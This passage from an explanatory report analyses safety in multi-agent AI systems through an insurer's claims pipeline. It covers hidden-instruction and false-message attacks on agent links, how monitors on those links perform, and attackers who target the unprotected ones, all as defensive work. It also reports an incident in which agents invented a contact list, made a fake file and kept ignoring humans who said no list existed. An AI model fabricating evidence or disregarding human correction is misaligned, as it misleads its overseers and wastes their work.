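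*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a 2026 survey of medical agents, goes further and describes resilience as depending on topology rather than individual accuracy. But in Barrak's chain, replacing three GPT-4o agents with three Gemini agents raised accuracy on the exam questions from 77.2% to 93.5% without any change to the structure. Reid and colleagues also treat the reliability of single agents as central to how often cascading failures occur.

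Both sides have evidence because an error's survival depends on both the topology and the agents. In a simple model, the topology determines how many agents in a row, n, an error must pass through. If each agent lets it through with probability q, the error survives with probability qⁿ. Over four agents, an error survives 66% of the time if q = 0.9 but only 6% of the time if q = 0.5. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) develops a fuller model that combines each agent's measured response to errors with the topology, where the error enters and the choice of final output.

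In the credit experiment, whether a change in topology raised or lowered approval rates depended on the model. Moving from the sequential to the parallel arrangement raised the small Llama model's average approval rate from 81.4% to 98.3%, but lowered the large model's from 83.1% to 81.7%.

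## Using a classification in a safety analysis

Whether an error survives depends on both the topology and the agents, so a safety analysis has to record both before anyone chooses safeguards. Reid and colleagues offer a causal model for this. A risk factor is a condition of the deployment that makes a failure more likely, though a system can have several risk factors and still work well. A failure mode is a specific way the system goes wrong, and a consequence is the resulting harm. In the insurer's case, the risk factor is that only one agent reads the date the customer wrote. The failure mode is an error that passes from agent to agent, and the consequence is that the insurer refuses a customer who had cover.

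The model has four kinds of safeguard:

- Prevention stops a risk factor from leading to a failure, for example by sending unclear dates back to the customer.
- Recovery detects a failure under way and limits the harm, for example by reopening a refused claim.
- Foundational measures, such as logs and agent identities, support the other safeguards.
- Assurance tests whether prevention and recovery work.

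One risk factor can contribute to several failure modes, and a safeguard can address more than one failure mode. Reid and colleagues don't prescribe a set of safeguards, because it may be worth spending much more to guard against a failure on a 30,000-dollar claim than against the same failure on a 300-dollar one.

### Structural facts as risk factors

Many of the risk factors are facts that a good profile of the system already contains.

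| Structural fact | Dimension | Failures it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hand over work in free text | Channel | Misunderstandings, spreading errors, leaks of private data |
| Several agents share a base model | Roles | Spreading errors, agreement on a wrong answer |
| Agents can delegate to others or create them | Control flow | Use of another agent's permissions, workers that keep running after their supervisor has stopped |
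| Several agents each hold part of the record of a task | Graph and channel | Causes that nobody can trace, reasoning that reviewers can't follow |
| No agent checks the result against the original task | Roles | Spreading errors, gradual drift from the facts |

### Drawing every link in the claims system

The insurer's message diagram has eight links, but a safety analysis also needs to cover the customer, the human claims handler and everything the agents share. For the table, we assume that the archive stores past claims in the customers' own words.

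| Link | What it carries | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to intake, and back | Form, emails and photographs; questions about missing papers | None |
| Customer to damage estimate | Stored photographs, with any text in them | None |
| Earlier customers to damage estimate and fraud check | Descriptions in archived claims | None |
| Intake to each of the other four agents | Claim record | Format and range of each field |
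| Damage estimate to fraud check | Itemised repair cost | Items add up to the total |
| Each of the three checks to decision writer | Findings, costs and risk score, with reasons | Required fields are present |
| Fraud check to damage estimate, and to itself | Flags in the archive | None |
| Decision writer to claims handler | Draft decision and letter | The handler reads it |

That makes 16 links, twice as many as in the message diagram.

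An incident in the AI Village shows why shared files belong in the diagram. In mid-2025, according to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while several agents were planning an event. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for it, although humans repeatedly told them there was no list. A label showing who had created the file, and on what evidence, would have helped.

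The next step is to mark owners, models and permissions. The insurer owns all five agents, but it is not known who owns whatever submits the claim. Suppose the intake agent runs on a small model and the other four agents share a larger one. The permissions are unchanged, so only the human handler can approve a payment.

### Tracing outside content to a payment

An analyst can trace how far outside content can travel by marking every agent that can receive something from the customer, then every agent that can receive something from a marked agent, and so on until no new ones appear. The first round marks intake, the damage estimate and the fraud check. The second adds the policy check and the decision writer, and the third reaches the claims handler. Outside content can therefore influence every agent, but none of them can approve a payment.

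Influence can take the form of a wrong value or a hidden instruction. The policy check receives only fixed fields, so it can receive a false date but not a hidden instruction, unless it opens the attached documents. The decision writer is more exposed to hidden instructions because the fraud check gives its reasons in prose and might repeat something a customer wrote.

Without a human's approval, an outsider can at most get a claim held and a lasting fraud flag placed, possibly on someone else's record. A wrong payment needs the handler's approval, so preventing one depends heavily on the handler's attention. Reid and colleagues warn that people who approve many automated outputs start to trust them too much, and that repeated requests wear down their scrutiny. They recommend planting known errors in the normal queue. If the handlers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the insurer knows that they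 miss about 30% of such errors.

### The weak point for the accident date

The five agents alone have no cut vertex, but adding the handler makes the decision writer a cut vertex, because the handler receives input only from that agent. Drawing a separate graph for each important fact also helps. In the graph for the accident date as the customer wrote it, every path runs through intake. The other four agents never receive the original "3/5", and because they share a model, they may overlook the same warning signs.

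A calendar on the web form would easily solve this for claims filed there. For dates in emails and invoices, the insurer could change the graph so that a program copies the date exactly as written and sends it to the policy check alongside intake's reading. The policy check would look up the cover under each possible reading and, if the results differed, have intake ask the customer.

A numerical date is ambiguous when the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month. This applies to 12 × 12 − 12 = 132 days a year, or 36%. Asking about every ambiguous date would annoy many customers. If the two readings lead to different cover in 5% of ambiguous cases, the insurer needs to ask about only 1.8% of claims with numerical dates.

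| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 16 | 18 |
| Routes by which the policy check learns the date | 1 | 2 |
| Agents that a customer's prose can reach | 4 | 4 |
| Loops among the agents | 2 | 3 |
| Extra questions per 10,000 claims with numerical dates | 0 | About 180 |

The change prevents one agent's misreading from determining, unnoticed, whether the customer had cover. It delays some customers, and the new loop needs a limit, such as one question per claim. It also gives outside input another way into the system, so the new link should accept only digits and separators. The policy check's request to intake should be a fixed code, because otherwise the policy check could make intake ask for anything.

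The change doesn't correct a wrong date when both readings of the date lead to the same cover. The fraud check might then compare photographs from May with an accident dated March, and flag an honest customer. The insurer therefore also needs a recovery measure that lets a person withdraw a flag and logs the reason for each flag.

### Ranking the links that most need protection

Checking every message takes time and sometimes blocks harmless ones. *MESA* tests a way to rank links before any attack has occurred. A link e gets the score

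score(e) = (1/8) · Σ r(e)

where r(e) is its rank from 0 to 1 on each of eight measures, reversed where a high value means less risk. Six measures come from the graph, such as the share of shortest paths that use the link and whether there is another route. The other two are the drops in accuracy in the removal and filler tests described earlier.

In the main test, which resembles the claims system, five agents decided on refunds, exchanges and repairs, and each saw only part of the evidence. A language model replaced the messages on each link in turn with relevant but false ones. An attack counted as successful if the system then failed a task it had previously got right. The next table gives the share of successful attacks that entered through the selected links.

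| Links selected | Full ranking | Graph measures only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 33.9% | 16.9% | 15.5% |
| Top 20% | 42.9% | 24.9% | 22.0% |

A perfect ranking, based on the actual results of the attacks, would have covered 39.6% with the top 10% of links. Random choice covers more than 10% because the method rounds up to whole links, and one link is a quarter of the links in a five-agent chain.

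The ranking works well, but the graph measures alone are barely better than chance. Most of the benefit comes from running the system and seeing which messages it depends on. The test used small open-weight models and 20 tasks, so the exact percentages may not hold for other systems.

The researchers then put a detector on the selected links to block claims that the receiver's other evidence didn't support. Monitoring the fifth of links chosen by the ranking prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% for random placement. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was 93.3%, about four points lower than with random placement. Monitoring every link prevented 34.0% of attacks and lowered accuracy to 90.9%. The ranking therefore prevented nearly as many attacks as this detector could, but the detector missed about two thirds of attacks even with every link monitored.

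An attacker who knows which links the defender protects can use the others. In tests on chains, rings and stars, such an attacker succeeded 58.3% of the time when the defender always protected the same two links. The rate fell to 47.8% when the defender chose two at random from the top four before each run.

Most outsiders can't rewrite internal messages, and attacks through the links they could plausibly reach succeeded much less often, 5% to 18% of the time. Protecting the highest-ranked of these links reduced the success rate of attacks on the star from 16.3% to 10.4% but made no difference in the ring or the complete graph. False database records did more damage than false customer messages because the other agents treated them as facts. The insurer therefore has reason to prioritize checking archived claims over protecting the messages between its own agents.

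### Diagnosing a failure from the system's shape

After a failure, knowing a system's structure can help an analyst decide what to look for. In the diagnosis test by Liu and colleagues described earlier, a small model scored 0.350 when given a log and information about the system's class, double its score from the same log alone. A stronger model scored 0.372 from the log alone, but for 1,000 logs from one system, the small model would cost about 6% as much.

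The output is a type of failure, not the agent or step that caused it. If a layered system wrongly refuses a claim, the output might lead an investigator to look for information that an agent withheld or ignored. The investigator would still have to find out that nobody compared the accident date with the photographs.

A much simpler classifier, trained on 17 features of the logs and their structure, scored 0.490 on frameworks included in its training data, higher than either language model. It scored 0.226 on a framework that was not included. An insurer with many labelled failures could train its own classifier, but would probably have to retrain it after the multi-agent system is redesigned.

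### A notation for feedback

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) study risks to large parts of society and propose a graphical notation called Agentology. Its structure diagrams use different symbols for deterministic agents, probabilistic agents and humans, and different lines for one-way information, two-way communication and coordination through the environment. A second kind of diagram shows processes in order, with dashed arrows where a later process affects an earlier one.

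The insurer could use this notation to add its customers, handlers and fraud flags to the diagram. The notation has no symbols for owners, models or permissions, so these would have to be added as text. It also uses the same line for informing an agent and for delegating a task to it, so the diagram would not show whether one agent is only sending information to another or deciding what it does.

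Darius and colleagues connect such diagrams to J. Fromm's typology of emergent behaviour, which groups systems by how the behaviour of the whole feeds back to its parts.

| Type | Feedback from the whole to its parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | None | A mechanical watch |
| IIa | Reinforcing and inhibiting, in balance | Models trained on web text that people correct |
| IIb | Only reinforcing or only inhibiting | Models trained on each other's uncorrected mistakes |
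| III | Many loops at once | Echo chambers on social media |

They leave out a fourth type, which covers events on the scale of the origin of life. They also consider type I irrelevant to interacting AI agents because its parts are deterministic or passive. That judgment seems hasty, because one misread date can harm a customer in a single pass even if the claims system has no archive and therefore no feedback among its agents.

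With the archive, the system has a reinforcing loop, since one fraud flag makes another more likely. Darius and colleagues describe a similar loop in a welfare scenario, where one agency's "high-risk" label spreads to others and each new decision seems to confirm it. If each wrong flag leads on average to g more, one mistake produces

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

wrong flags in total, as long as g is below 1. With g = 0.9, the total is 10. If a person clears half of the wrong flags before any agent reads them, g falls to 0.45 and the total to 1.8. The reviewer supplies the inhibiting feedback that the loop lacked.

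A separate list sorts 17 risks into seven groups, such as start-up risks, where a system reinforces an early mistake, and exit risks, where agents abandon a system they distrust. The list comes from published studies and two invented scenarios, so it shows what could happen but not how often. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that structure indicates only the form an effect may take and can't be used to predict the effect itself. Their notation has a syntax but no formal semantics, so a program can't calculate a risk from a diagram.

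### What a diagram leaves out

The 16 links form a declared graph, made up of the links the insurer knows about and permits. A given claim may use only a few of them, or an unlisted one, such as a link through a calendar. Test runs help show which links are used, but *MESA* can't yet rank links to workers that exist for only one task, because its method needs links that persist from run to run. Its ranking also needs updating whenever the insurer changes a component.

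A diagram also doesn't show intent or competence. An honest estimator, a careless one and one that pads its bills can all have the same links. The owner's name gives a clue to the motive, but measuring competence requires testing the estimator on claims with known repair costs. Good results for each agent aren't enough. Reid and colleagues warn that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and recommend running the whole system in a sandbox over many rounds, with deliberate faults such as delayed or contradictory messages.

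Even a complete diagram may not show which agent caused a failure. Qi and colleagues note that how agents collaborate affects which failures people can observe and attribute. Reid and colleagues distinguish an incomplete record, which better logging can fix, from a complete record in which the decisive step is hard to find. Sometimes no decisive step exists. For example, suppose the price of parts rises, so an insurer's damage estimate agent correctly reports a higher cost, and the fraud check flags the claim as unusually expensive. On the customer's next claim, the estimate agent detects the flag and itemises more carefully, which raises the total and leads to another flag. Each action is defensible, but an honest customer now has two fraud flags. For such cases, Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to a role in advance. The insurer could make one manager responsible for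 all fraud flags, whichever agent contributed to them.
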